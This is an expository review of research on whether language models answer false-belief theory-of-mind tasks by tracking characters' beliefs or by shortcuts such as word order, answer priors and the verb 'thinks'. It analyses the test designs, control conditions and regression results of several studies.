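# Shortcut explanations for language models' success on false-belief questions

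## The false-belief test as a text, and what would count as a shortcut

A false-belief task is a short story in which a character's belief no longer matches the facts, followed by a question about what that character thinks or will do. In the best-known kind, someone puts an object away and leaves, another person moves it, and the listener has to say where the first person will look for it when they return. Psychologists devised such stories in the early 1980s to find out when children begin to understand that people act on their beliefs, even mistaken ones. The ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and other mental states to people is called "theory of mind", and the false-belief task became its standard test.

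Researchers now put the same stories to large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. The models have done well. Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, solved 75% of his tasks. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) compares this to the performance of six-year-olds. Researchers disagree about why the models succeed. A model might work out what the character believes, or it might reach the right word from cues in the text that happen to point to the same answer, such as the verb "thinks", a familiar plot, or the order in which the story mentions the two places.

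### The two classic tasks

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the first false-belief test in 1983. A boy called Maxi puts chocolate in one kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. His mother moves it to another cupboard, Maxi comes back, and the child being tested has to point to where Maxi will look. In an unexpected-transfer task like this one, somebody moves an object while the character who placed it is away. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the original place in both of the scenes they watched, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. When the four- to six-year-olds went wrong, they had lost track of the first location in only about a fifth of cases, so forgetting explains little of this. Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) note that young children typically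 name the place where the object actually is.

Two years later Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified the story for autistic children and told it with two dolls, Sally and Anne. Bloom and German (2000) call this the standard version and stress that it is still hard. A child has to follow two characters, realize that Sally could not have seen the switch, and remember both where the chocolate was and where it is now.

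The second classic, the unexpected-contents task, needs only a container whose label or appearance is misleading. In Barreau's (1999) description, an experimenter shows a child a tube of Smarties, a brand of sweets, and asks what is in it. The child says "Smarties", and the experimenter takes off the top and tips out pencils. In the form that Hedger and Fabricius describe in *True Belief Belies False Belief* (2011), the pencil then goes back into the packet, and the child has to say what a friend waiting outside will think is in there, just from looking. Barreau credits the task to Perner, Leekam and Wimmer. In *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief* (1987), they also checked whether the youngest children might fail for more mundane reasons, such as forgetting the facts, not understanding the ordinary expectations that mislead people, or misinterpreting the question.

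The test uses a false belief because a subject with no notion of belief can get a true-belief story right by reporting the facts. The facts and the belief lead to different answers only when the character is mistaken. This reasoning goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's 1978 commentary on experiments in which chimpanzees seemed to predict what a person would do next. As Hedger and Fabricius recount, the chimpanzees might have just associated familiar actions with familiar outcomes.

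The false-belief test changes somewhat when a puppet show becomes a written story. Hu and colleagues point out that people watching a scene choose what to attend to, whereas in a story the writer has chosen each detail, and readers look for the reason. In one of Kosinski's items, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". We are told that there is no chocolate in the bag, that Sam has never seen it before and that she cannot see inside. The wording can therefore help or mislead a reader in ways that have little to do with beliefs.

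### The wine story in four versions

*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) includes a transfer story that shows how a careful text version of the false-belief test works. David and Marta bring home wine for a party. David stores it in the garage (the start location) and takes a drink from the fridge. He then goes out for snacks. While he is gone, Marta moves the wine to the fridge (the end location) because she would rather have it cold. David comes back and wants to serve the wine.

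That is the false-belief version. Its true-belief control is a closely matched story in which the character knows the facts. David watches Marta move the wine and only then goes out for snacks. He leaves and returns in both versions, so his absence alone doesn't distinguish them. They differ in his knowledge state, which depends on whether he saw the move.

The last sentence, which the model has to complete, also comes in two forms. An explicit cue refers to David's belief, as in "David thinks the wine is in the". An implicit cue mentions only his action, as in "David goes to get the wine from the". Two knowledge states and two cues make four versions. With either cue, the right answer is the garage if David missed the move and the fridge if he saw it.

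The story belongs to a set of twelve that Sean Trott, Cameron Jones and colleagues wrote for *Do Large Language Models Know What Humans Know?* (2023). Each story names both locations twice, and the order varies independently each time. David can store the wine in the garage and then take a drink from the fridge, or take the drink first. The drink seems to be there only so that the text can name the fridge before the move. Marta can move the wine out of the garage and into the fridge, or into the fridge from the garage. The two choices of order and the four versions give 16 texts per story, and 192 in all.

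### Getting an answer out of a model

One method reads the model's probabilities directly. After "David thinks the wine is in the", a model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Rivière and colleagues take the probabilities of the two locations and compute the log-odds:

log-odds = log₂ ( *p*(start) / *p*(end) )

A value of 2 means that the model gives "garage" four times the probability of "fridge", a value of −1 means it gives "garage" half the probability, and zero means the two are equally probable. Rivière and colleagues count a positive value as correct in a false-belief story, and a value of zero or below as correct in a true-belief one. The score compares only these two words, so a model still gets a score if it gives "kitchen" a much higher probability than either.

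Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, ran the same 192 texts on 17 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They treat the location to which the model assigns the higher probability as its answer. They first correct each probability so that it covers the whole word and not just the start of a longer one, because many models split words into pieces.

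The other method is to ask "Where will David look for the wine?" and read the reply. This works even when a company doesn't give outsiders access to the probabilities. But the reply may be hedged or name a third place, and someone has to decide how to score it.

The choice of method matters more for some models than for others. Base models are trained only to predict text, so completing a sentence matches their training. Instruction-tuned models are also trained to follow requests. Reasoning models are further trained to work through problems, usually by writing out steps before they answer, and a fixed sentence with one word missing leaves no room for those steps. Kouwenhoven and colleagues scored all three kinds on completions, so a poor result for a reasoning model is weak evidence about how it would answer an open question.

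### Two explanations that predict different answers

Belief tracking means working out an answer from what a character has seen, been told or inferred, and updating the answer when that information changes. A shortcut is a rule that gives the right answer on the test items by using a cue other than the character's information, and that fails when the two lead to different answers.

Belief tracking and a shortcut can give the same answer to a single false-belief story, but a researcher can tell them apart by changing one thing at a time. If David watches the move, belief tracking gives the fridge instead of the garage, while a rule that ignores what he saw gives the same answer as before. If the events stay the same but "goes to get" replaces "thinks", belief tracking gives the same answer because David has seen the same things, while a rule that depends on the verb gives a different one.

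Hu and colleagues use the mirror test to illustrate why the difference matters. An experimenter puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and holds up a mirror. A subject that reaches for its own forehead passes, because this is taken as a sign that it recognises itself. If an engineer programmed a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot came into view, the robot would also pass. That would not show that the robot recognises itself, or that the test was worthless for children.

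The table shows what five rules would score, in percent correct, on the four versions of the wine story, with the order of mention balanced within each version.

| Rule | Missed the move, "thinks" | Missed the move, "goes to get" | Saw the move, "thinks" | Saw the move, "goes to get" | Average, false-belief stories only | Average, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track David's belief | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
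| Always say the start location | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Always say the end location | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Say the last place mentioned | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Say "start" after "thinks", "end" otherwise | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

All the rules except belief tracking average 50%, as would any rule that depends only on features shared by a false-belief text and its true-belief version. The two versions have the same cue and order of mention but opposite correct answers. Such a rule gives the same answer to both, so it gets one right and one wrong. Mixtures of these rules also average 50%, as does tossing a coin.

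Without true-belief stories, a test cannot distinguish belief tracking from the rule "always say the start location". Both score 100% on false-belief stories, however many are added. False-belief stories catch the subjects Dennett worried about, who answer with the facts, but not a model that has learned to name the first hiding place. In the results of Kouwenhoven and colleagues, larger models did better on the false-belief stories and worse on the true-belief ones, so the false-belief results alone would have looked like progress.

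The overall average is not enough either, because four different rules all score 50%. Their scores in the separate cells differ. A pattern of high, low, low, high suggests reliance on the verb, and many of the open models show a milder form of it. Readers should not expect a perfect first row, even from people. Kouwenhoven and colleagues cite a human score of 83% on the false-belief stories, and adults seem to find the true-belief stories slightly harder.

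### Rules that the four versions let through

Child psychologists have had a similar debate. Hedger and Fabricius defend the idea that many four- and five-year-olds pass false-belief tasks without attributing any belief. They argue that the child reasons that Maxi cannot see the chocolate, so he does not know where it is, so he will get it wrong. With two cupboards, the only wrong place to look is the empty one, which is also the correct answer. The same reasoning fails when Maxi has watched the move before going out. He still cannot see the chocolate when he returns, so the child predicts he will look in the empty cupboard. In one study that gave children both kinds of task, 25% of the five-and-a-half-year-olds passed the false-belief task and failed the true-belief one, while 58% passed both. Perner and Horn concluded in 2003 that their own data refuted the hypothesis, but Hedger and Fabricius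 dispute that conclusion.

Applied to the wine story, this rule would score the same as "always say the start location", although it isn't a pure shortcut because it uses what the character can see now and ignores only what he saw earlier. The rule also exposes a weakness in comparing two completions. If the garage is the only wrong place offered, predicting that David will look in the wrong place is the same as predicting that he will look in the garage. Fabricius and a colleague addressed this problem in tests of children by adding a third, irrelevant option, and many children who had passed the standard tasks chose it.

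Another kind of rule passes all four versions. In the true-belief wine story, David "watches" Marta move the wine, and the word is missing from the false-belief version. The same is true of the sample story that Kouwenhoven and colleagues print, in which Seana moves Ed's keys from the hall to the study. A model that gave the end location whenever "watches" appeared, and the start location otherwise, would score 100% in every cell for both stories. The argument about twins doesn't rule this out, because the twins differ in that word. But the rule would fail if Ed watched television while Seana moved the keys behind his back. Detecting it requires an edited story, with a small change that alters what the character should believe but keeps most of the wording.

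## Answer priors: guessing from word order, frequency and association

The crudest shortcuts are answer priors, preferences for one answer regardless of what the character knows. A model might favour the place mentioned last in the story, the word repeated most often, or, if the story is about a cat, a box over a basket because cats and boxes often appear together in its training text. In a badly designed set of questions, the preferred answer can be correct nearly every time.

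Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, measured what looks like one of these preferences. In one of his stories, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. Kosinski gave GPT-4 the story one sentence at a time and checked at each step how it completed "John will look for the cat in the". Before the story mentioned where the cat was, the model chose "box" 61% of the time and "basket" 31%. Once John had put the cat in the basket, "basket" rose to about 100%, and it stayed there after Mark moved the cat. The early preference might come from an association between cats and boxes, or from the story listing the box before the basket. Either way, the sentence in which John puts the cat in the basket overrode it, though in a weaker model the preference might have determined the answer.

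### Question sets with a fixed order of events

Aida Nematzadeh and colleagues tested an earlier generation of neural networks on false-belief questions in *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (2018). According to Ma, Gao and Xu's *ToMChallenges* (2023), none of the networks succeeded. In 2019, Matthew Le, Y-Lan Boureau and Maximilian Nickel examined the existing question sets and found that each type of task followed one rigid sequence of events, so a model could do well by learning the sequence instead of reasoning.

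A story from Ma and colleagues shows how a model could guess from word order, although they did not train any model on it. Neila and Juanita see a closet and a cabinet in an attic, and find a towel in the closet. Juanita leaves, and Neila moves the towel to the cabinet. The story names each container twice, so counting mentions doesn't help, but the closet is mentioned first and the cabinet last. A network trained on thousands of stories with this plot and only the names changed could learn to answer with the last container mentioned when asked where the towel is now, and the first when asked where Juanita will look. It would answer both questions correctly without using the fact that Juanita left.

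Le and colleagues responded with a new set of computer-generated stories, ToMi, and new scoring methods. They added distractors, irrelevant material that breaks up the fixed sequence, and asked several kinds of question about each story: where the object is, where it was before, where each character will look, and where one character thinks the other will look. Ma and colleagues left distractors out of their set. They argue that distractors matter mainly when a model trains on the stories, and that they were testing models without such training. That seems right for patterns a model could learn only from the set itself, but the argument does not apply to preferences the model already has, such as a general tendency to choose the first container in a list.

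Maarten Sap and colleagues (2022) later tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on the ToMi questions. *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory* (Jones, Trott and Bergen, 2024) reports that GPT-3 was nearly perfect on the factual questions, so it could follow where things were, and got 60% of the belief questions right. The 60% is harder to interpret, because a model that always named the start location would score the same if that were the right answer to 60% of the belief questions. Readers need the frequency of the most common answer to interpret a score like this, and preferably a human score, which ToMi lacks.

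### What cancels each preference

Each prior has a fairly simple remedy. The writer of the test breaks the link between the preferred answer and the correct one.

| Preference | How it can give right answers by accident | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The first or last place mentioned | The stories always introduce the start location first | Write every story in both orders |
| The word that occurs most often | The story repeats the start location more than the end location | Name both the same number of times |
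| The container that usually goes with the object | The wine really is in the fridge | Swap the containers, or change only what the character saw |
| The first option in a list | Option A is usually correct | Ask again with the options swapped |
| The commonest answer in the set | Most stories have the start location as the answer | Use equal numbers of each answer |

Which of these priors matter depends on the question's format. Ma and colleagues ask the towel question in six formats, including multiple choice with the options "A. cabinet" and "B. closet". A model that always picks A gets this version wrong but gets it right when the options are swapped, so it earns no credit if the tester asks both versions and requires both answers to be correct. In their true-or-false format, the model judges a statement about each container, so a model that always says "true" gets one of the two right.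 Sentence completion avoids this problem because it lists no options, but the model can still favor a word because it is common or because it fits the object.

### Kosinski's bundles of sixteen

Kosinski combined several of these controls in his 40 tasks, 20 with unexpected contents and 20 with unexpected transfers. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the stories in August 2021. The models' training data ended before September of that year, so they are unlikely to have seen these particular stories. Kosinski revised the tasks in June and November 2023 on reviewers' advice.

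Each task has eight versions. In the false-belief version of the popcorn story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and does not look inside. In the three true-belief controls, she looks inside, the label is correct, or a cousin phones to tell her about the popcorn and she believes the cousin. Similarly, in the controls for the cat story, John is still there when Mark moves the cat, Mark phones to tell him, or Mark plays with the cat and puts it back in the same basket. The other four versions repeat the first four with popcorn and chocolate swapped, or the box and the basket.

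For every version, the model completes one sentence about the facts and another about the belief. In the first, Sam opens the bag and sees what it is full of, and in the second, she calls a friend to say what the bag she has just found is full of. Each task has 16 completions, for a total of 640. Kosinski gave credit for a task only if the model got all 16 right, which is a strict form of bundle scoring.

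He also balanced the word counts in the contents stories. The sentence "There is no chocolate in the bag" gives "chocolate" as many mentions as "popcorn". The transfer stories are less balanced. In the cat story, the basket gets four mentions and the box three, so a preference for the more frequent word favours the correct answer in the false-belief version but gives the wrong answer when John is there for the move.

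Reversal and true-belief controls detect different shortcuts. Reversal, which swaps popcorn and chocolate in the story, exposes a model that favors the word "popcorn". It does not expose a model that always names the snack mentioned second, because both versions mention the bag's real contents first, and the second snack is therefore always the one Sam falsely believes is inside. The true-belief control exposes this model because Sam has looked inside the bag, which makes the first snack the correct answer.

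The table shows how some simple rules would score on the 16 completions of the popcorn task, based on Kosinski's wording and assuming that the reversed versions swap the two snacks throughout.

| Rule | Right out of 16 | Solves the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Always say "popcorn" | 8 | No |
| Name the first snack mentioned | 14 | No |
| Name the last snack mentioned | 6 | No |
| Name the contents when Sam looks, the label when she phones | 12 | No |
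| Toss a coin for each completion | 8 on average | Once in 65,536 attempts |

The second row shows why whole bundles are scored. A model that always named the first snack mentioned would report the real contents every time, and would get 88% of the completions right without attributing a single false belief. The answers have the kind of imbalance described in the previous table. Each false-belief story has three true-belief controls, so the real state of affairs is the correct answer to three-quarters of the belief questions. A model that prefers the facts would therefore do well if each question were scored separately, but it scores zero when whole bundles are scored.

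### The arithmetic of bundle scoring

If a model guesses at random between two answers, and each guess is independent of the others, its chance of getting *k* questions right is 1/2^*k*. That is 1/4 for two questions, 1/16 for four, and 1/65,536 for sixteen. Each of Kosinski's 40 tasks requires sixteen correct answers, so a guessing model would solve 0.0006 tasks on average, which makes luck a negligible concern.

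A model that always gives the same answer fails any bundle whose questions have different correct answers, even a bundle of two, which random guessing between two answers would pass a quarter of the time. But if all the questions in a bundle have the same correct answer, a model that always gives that answer passes, however long the bundle is. In one analysis, Kouwenhoven and colleagues count a story as correct only if the model gets it right both with "thinks" and with "goes to get". A model that always names the start location passes every such pair for false-belief stories and fails every one for true-belief stories, so the two scores need to appear side by side, as they do in that study.

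A model that answers most questions correctly can also score low on bundles. If its errors were scattered at random, a model with 90% accuracy on individual questions would solve about 19% of tasks with 16 questions each, and one with 98% accuracy would solve about 72%. A large gap between two bundle scores can therefore come from a modest gap in accuracy. Real errors probably cluster in particular stories, in which case a given bundle score corresponds to lower accuracy than it would if errors were random.

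### The scores, and what the controls took away

The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 18 of the 20 tasks with unexpected contents and 12 of the 20 with unexpected transfers, or 75% overall. Two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-3-davinci-003 and ChatGPT-3.5-turbo, solved 20% each, and GPT-3-davinci-002 solved 5%. The seven smaller or older models solved none. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), has the same design and main scores.

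These figures are much lower than the ones that made the study famous. Its first version, from early 2023, had no true-belief controls, and Jones and colleagues report that GPT-3-davinci-002 scored 70% on it. The drop to 5% reflects both the added controls and the rewording of the stories. Kosinski separates the two effects for davinci-003, whose score fell from 90% to 60% when he revised the items and from 60% to 20% when he added the controls. Davinci-003 solved 24 tasks when only the false-belief story and its reversal counted, but it got at least one control wrong in 16 of them. So in most of its apparent successes, it did not reliably adjust its answers when the character had the facts. GPT-4 fell only from 95% to 75% over both changes together.

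The comparison with six-year-olds rests on average scores by age from a meta-analysis of 178 studies of children. Kosinski notes that his scoring is stricter than the usual scoring for humans. The children did not have to get 16 answers right to earn one point, so the comparison may understate the model's performance. It is weak evidence either way, since the tasks and the scoring both differ.

### A word rule that still passes

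A rule based on telltale words can solve these bundles, though guessing and fixed preferences cannot. In the cat story, the rule would name the place where John put the cat if the sentence is about where John will look and the story contains "While John is away" but not the word "believes". In all other cases, it would name the last place mentioned. This gets all 16 completions right, in both directions. It would fail if John watched the move on a camera while he was away.

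The rule looks contrived, and Kosinski reasonably argues that a surface pattern is less likely to produce the right set of answers across three slightly different controls and their reversals. Still, the controls follow a template, and phrases such as "John believes Mark" and "Sam believes her cousin" recur across stories. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) accept that his controls were meant to exclude simple heuristics, but want researchers to test further alternatives, such as associative learning. They take the idea from work on children and animals, where researchers build the case for theory of mind gradually from different kinds of evidence. Tomer Ullman's edits of Kosinski's stories are one attempt to make such rules fail.

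Another of Kosinski's arguments for a common ability behind the scores is that results on the contents and transfer tasks correlate at 0.98 across the 11 models. But seven of the models scored zero on both, which raises the correlation, and a general ability to follow a story would also improve both scores.

### The same passages in every order

The 2023 study by Trott, Jones and colleagues, the source of the wine story, controls for position more directly. Its 192 passages balance the order and number of times the locations are mentioned, and the right answer is the start location in 96 passages and the end location in the other 96. A rule that uses only position therefore scores exactly 50%.

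The battery does not swap the locations themselves. David always stores the wine in the garage and Marta always moves it to the fridge, so a model that associates wine with fridges has a constant pull towards the end location. The log-odds show what happens to this pull. Suppose it lowers the log-odds by 2 in every version, while the model's response to David's knowledge adds 1 when he missed the move and subtracts 1 when he saw it:

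missed the move: −2 + 1 = −1

saw the move: −2 − 1 = −3

Both values are negative, so the model gives "fridge" the higher probability both times and scores 50%. Yet the log-odds differ by 2 between the versions, and the model's bias toward "fridge" cancels out of that difference. A model can therefore be sensitive to the knowledge state and still score at chance. The difference in log-odds shows whether the knowledge state has any influence, while accuracy shows only whether that influence is strong enough to decide the answer.

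The 2023 study tested only GPT-3 text-davinci-002, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. The model got roughly three-quarters of the passages right, more than any position rule can but fewer than the human participants did. It appears to be the same davinci-002 that solved only 5% of Kosinski's bundles. The two results are compatible because solving a bundle takes sixteen correct answers, and a model that is right three-quarters of the time will rarely get all sixteen.

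### Forty-one open models

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, repeated the test on 41 open-weight models from five families (Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5). For each model, they fitted a regression predicting the log-odds from the knowledge state, the wording of the final sentence, and the first and last places mentioned. They then removed the knowledge state and checked whether the predictions got worse. Because 41 tests will produce some positive results by chance, they applied a statistical correction that requires stronger evidence in each test.

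Fourteen of the 41 models (34%) passed. All fourteen correctly gave the end location a higher probability when the character had seen the move. The other 27 may also be sensitive to what the character saw, because the set has only 12 scenarios and the correction makes a weak effect easy to miss.

Average accuracy across the 41 models was 56.4%. The best models, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), reached 74.5%, about the same as GPT-3. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Neither the amount of training text nor instruction tuning made a clear difference once the regression accounted for model size. Seven further models, most of them with 70 billion parameters or more, were all sensitive to the knowledge state, but they scored between 57.8% and 73.4%, below the best smaller models.

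Trott and colleagues also checked whether sentence completion had put instruction-tuned models at a disadvantage. They rephrased the last sentence as a question for 21 of these models, and average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%. The best models did not improve. Trott and colleagues did not test closed frontier models but think it plausible that these would do better.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues also found that larger models score higher. Averaged over their four conditions, OLMo 2 at the end of its main training phase scores 52% with 1 billion parameters, 57% with 7 billion, 64% with 13 billion and 73% with 32 billion. As their false-belief and true-belief scores showed, such an average can rise while scores on one half of the test fall. Their average for the 13-billion model is about ten points below the figure from Trott and colleagues for the same size. The two groups differ in how they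 handle words that a model splits into pieces, and they may have used models from different stages of training, so method alone could explain a gap of this size.

### Do the models' probabilities account for people's answers?

People got about 82.7% of the passages right. Each of the 613 participants read one passage without its last sentence, then typed the missing word on a new page. Jones and colleagues recruited 1,156 people and dropped 513 for failing at least one of two questions about where the object was at the start and at the end. The human score therefore describes people who remembered both locations, and the models faced no such filter. But the participants answered from memory, while the models had the whole passage available.

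Trott and colleagues tested whether text statistics alone could produce the human pattern. If they could, a model's log-odds should capture everything about the character's knowledge state that affects people's answers. The researchers predicted each person's answer, start or end, with two regressions. The first used the model's log-odds, the order of mention and the wording of the last sentence. The second added whether the character had seen the move. If the second regression did no better than the first, the model's probabilities would have "explained away" the human effect.

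A model's log-odds predicted people's answers much better when combined with the character's knowledge state. This held for all 41 models and for the seven larger ones too, because what the character had seen shifted people's answers between the start and end locations far more than it shifted any model's. People could therefore answer differently on two passages to which a model gave similar log-odds, and the knowledge state accounted for the difference. The best model's log-odds captured 26% of the variation in human answers across passages. Some of the rest must be noise, since 613 answers over 192 passages is only about three per passage.

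This result is evidence about where human ability comes from, but it does not establish how the models get their answers. A model could roughly track beliefs and still not fully account for the human effect, because its probabilities change too little. Trott and colleagues conclude that exposure to language can produce some sensitivity to what characters know, but that these models are less sensitive than humans.

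### How much position can explain

Preferences about order, frequency and association could have produced many of the early successes, because the early tests did not control for them. They cannot account for a score of 74.5% on the 192 passages, where following any one of them yields 50%, or for 30 solved bundles out of Kosinski's 40. The stronger models respond to some difference between passages where the character saw the move and passages where the character did not, though that difference may be only a word like "watches".

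The 41 open models averaged 56.4%, about what a model would score if it followed the knowledge state in 13% of the passages and a position preference in the rest. The same calculation puts that first share at 49% for the best models and 65% for people. These shares are only a way to interpret the scores, since a model need not divide its passages so neatly, but they suggest that priors could account for many of the average model's answers.

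Position also fails to explain the most regular errors. Kouwenhoven and colleagues note that OLMo 2's low scores in some conditions cannot come from a bias toward the place mentioned first or last, because the mentions are balanced. The errors also depend heavily on whether the last sentence uses "thinks" or "goes to get", and a bias based on the order of places in the story would not change with the verb.

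## Mental-state verbs: how “thinks” shifts the answer

In the wine story, "David thinks the wine is in the" and "David goes to get the wine from the" should be completed with the same word. But many open models consistently lean more towards the garage, where the wine was at the start, after "thinks" than after "goes to get". The garage is correct only if David didn't see the wine being moved.

### Why "thinks" hints at a mistake

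This preference plausibly comes from how people use the verb. "David knows the wine is in the fridge" presupposes that the wine is there. "David thinks the wine is in the fridge" does not, because "think" is a non-factive verb. A speaker who is sure that David is right would normally say "knows". Listeners expect this, so "thinks" suggests that the speaker had some reason to avoid the stronger verb. Linguists call this suggestion an anti-presupposition. Trott and colleagues take the idea from a 2008 paper by Emmanuel Chemla, according to which "David thinks P" weakly implies that P is false.

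The inference from "thinks" to "false" takes several steps, each with its own assumption:

1. The narrator wrote "thinks" although "knows" was available.
2. A narrator who believed P, and expected readers to accept it, would have written "knows". So the narrator does not believe P.
3. The narrator has a view about P one way or the other. So the narrator believes that P is false.
4. The narrator is reliable. So P is false.

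In conversation the third step is often doubtful, because the speaker may not know where the wine is. The narrator of a false-belief story always knows, so the hint that the belief is false should be stronger there. But a writer can still cancel the hint without contradiction, as in "David thinks the wine is in the fridge, and he's right".

In both versions of the wine story, the wine ends up in the fridge. If whatever follows "David thinks" is probably false, then the missing word is probably not "fridge", and the garage is the only other candidate. A model could reach "garage" this way by tracking the wine, without using what David saw. An even cruder rule, "say the start location after 'thinks'", wouldn't require tracking the wine. The two rules give the same answers on all 192 texts because the object always finishes at the end location.

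Trott and colleagues think a model could learn the link between "thinks" and falsehood from ordinary text if it has also learned to estimate whether the clause after the verb is true. Kouwenhoven and colleagues likewise expect writers to use "think" mostly when a belief differs from the facts. Both groups infer this from linguistic theory and from the models' answers. Counting such sentences in the training text would give more direct evidence, and OLMo 2's training text is public.

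### One shift, two opposite effects

Kouwenhoven and colleagues fitted a regression to their 17 models' answers to predict whether an answer is correct from the model's size, its type of training, the character's knowledge state, the final sentence and the combinations of these. Each coefficient is a change in the natural log of the odds of a correct answer, where the odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one.

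Replacing "thinks" with "goes to get" changes the log-odds of a right answer by −1.11 (95% interval −1.40 to −0.84). A model with three right answers for every wrong one would drop to about one for one. The effect of the ending also depends on whether the character saw the move, and the coefficient for that difference is 2.07 (interval 1.70 to 2.46). Kouwenhoven and colleagues call this a crossover because "thinks" raises accuracy when the character missed the move and lowers it when the character saw it.

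They describe the −1.11 as a general difficulty with implicit cues. But because the regression also includes the crossover, the −1.11 most likely applies only to false-belief stories, the baseline. The effect in true-belief stories would then be −1.11 + 2.07 = +0.96, nearly as large in the opposite direction. The OLMo 2 results fit this reading. Averaged over the four model sizes and both kinds of story, the models got 64% right with "goes to get" and 59% with "thinks", so the implicit ending was no harder for them overall.

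Two effects of equal size and opposite sign are what a single preference would produce. Suppose "thinks" raises the log-odds of the start location by *v*, whatever the character saw:

missed the move, start is correct: accuracy changes by +*v*

saw the move, end is correct: accuracy changes by −*v*

difference between the two: 2*v*

Accuracy here means the log-odds of a correct answer. If 2*v* is 2.07, then *v* is about 1.04, which multiplies the odds of the start location by 2.8. A single preference tied to the ending therefore accounts for the crossover, without requiring one mechanism that helps with false beliefs and another that interferes with true ones.

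Kouwenhoven and colleagues propose a slightly richer explanation, in which the verb combines with learned associations from stereotypical false-belief stories. They do not think the crossover rules out real reasoning about beliefs. A model might track David's belief to some extent and still change its answer because of the verb.

### OLMo 2 between the verb rule and belief tracking

The table shows how strong each of these influences is in the four sizes of OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. It gives the percentage of correct answers at the end of the main training phase, next to the scores for two pure rules. Each percentage covers 48 texts. The last two columns use the same results to compare counts of start-location answers. "Verb effect" is the number of start-location answers after "thinks" minus the number after "goes to get". "Knowledge effect" is the number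 when the character missed the move minus the number when the character saw it. Both have a maximum of 96.

| | Missed the move, "thinks" | Missed the move, "goes to get" | Saw the move, "thinks" | Saw the move, "goes to get" | Verb effect | Knowledge effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say "start" after "thinks", "end" otherwise | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 96 | 0 |
| Track the character's belief | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 96 |
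| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 29 | 25 | 75 | 77 | 3 | 3 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 56 | 4 | 69 | 100 | 40 | 14 |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion | 94 | 54 | 19 | 90 | 53 | 27 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 98 | 83 | 35 | 75 | 26 | 44 |

The 13-billion-parameter model shows the verb effect most clearly. On false-belief stories that ended with "thinks", it scored 94%, naming the start location 45 times. But with the same ending, it also named the start location in 39 of the 48 stories in which the character had watched the move. With "goes to get", the total fell from 26 in the false-belief stories to 5 in those where the character had watched. Oddly, the model responded more to the character's knowledge when the question didn't mention a mental state.

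When the prompt uses "thinks", what the character saw may still shift the 13-billion-parameter model's log-odds, but not by enough to reverse its answer.

The models of other sizes show different patterns. The smallest model favours the end location about three-quarters of the time and hardly responds to anything else. The 7-billion model also leans towards the end location, and only "thinks" shifts it away from that answer. In the 32-billion model, the knowledge effect is larger than the verb effect, and its scores are closer to those expected from belief tracking than from the verb rule. However, it gets only 35% of the true-belief stories right when they end with "thinks", which is below chance.

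Kouwenhoven and colleagues write at one point that the explicit ending hurts performance on false beliefs. But their accuracies are higher with that ending for every model size, though the difference for the smallest model is negligible.

### Larger models and further training

Each additional billion parameters raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.05 in the regression. The verb "thinks" could explain why larger models do better on false-belief stories and worse on true-belief ones. If larger models name the start location more often, that will raise the first score and lower the second, whether or not they understand beliefs better. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that larger models amplify a pattern in the training data.

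It is less clear whether the verb effect grows with model size. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found it about equally strong at all sizes, with an interval of −0.03 to 0.00 for the change per billion parameters. Trott and colleagues found a stronger effect in larger models. They estimated a verb coefficient for each of 41 models, where a negative value means more start answers after "thinks". The coefficient fell by an average of 2.04 for each tenfold increase in parameters. All seven larger models they tested separately had a significant effect in the same direction.

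The OLMo 2 results fit neither description well, since the verb effect rises up to 13 billion parameters and then halves. A few extreme models may also account for part of Trott and colleagues' slope. Their coefficients range from 1.5 to −11.67, and a value like −11.67 generally means that a model almost never departed from the pattern, so its exact size is not very informative. Very small models probably lack the effect because they barely respond to the stories, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that the effect then grows steadily with model size.

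Kouwenhoven and colleagues also tested a 2023 proposal by Max van Duijn and colleagues that instruction tuning might make models more attentive to other people's perspectives. The proposed reason was that instruction tuning rewards a model for cooperating with its user, much as people benefit from coordinating with each other. The results partly support this. Instruction-tuned models did better than base models, with a coefficient of 0.33, and they gained a further 0.37 on false-belief stories ending with "goes to get". Base models do worst on those stories, so the crossover shrank.

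Reasoning models had a higher overall coefficient, 0.74, but the crossover was larger. Their coefficients were −1.09 for false-belief stories with the implicit ending and −0.93 for true-belief stories. If the 0.74 again refers to the baseline, false-belief stories with "thinks", reasoning models gained only on those stories, where the verb already points to the right answer. On false-belief stories with the implicit ending, the coefficients add up to a net loss of 0.35.

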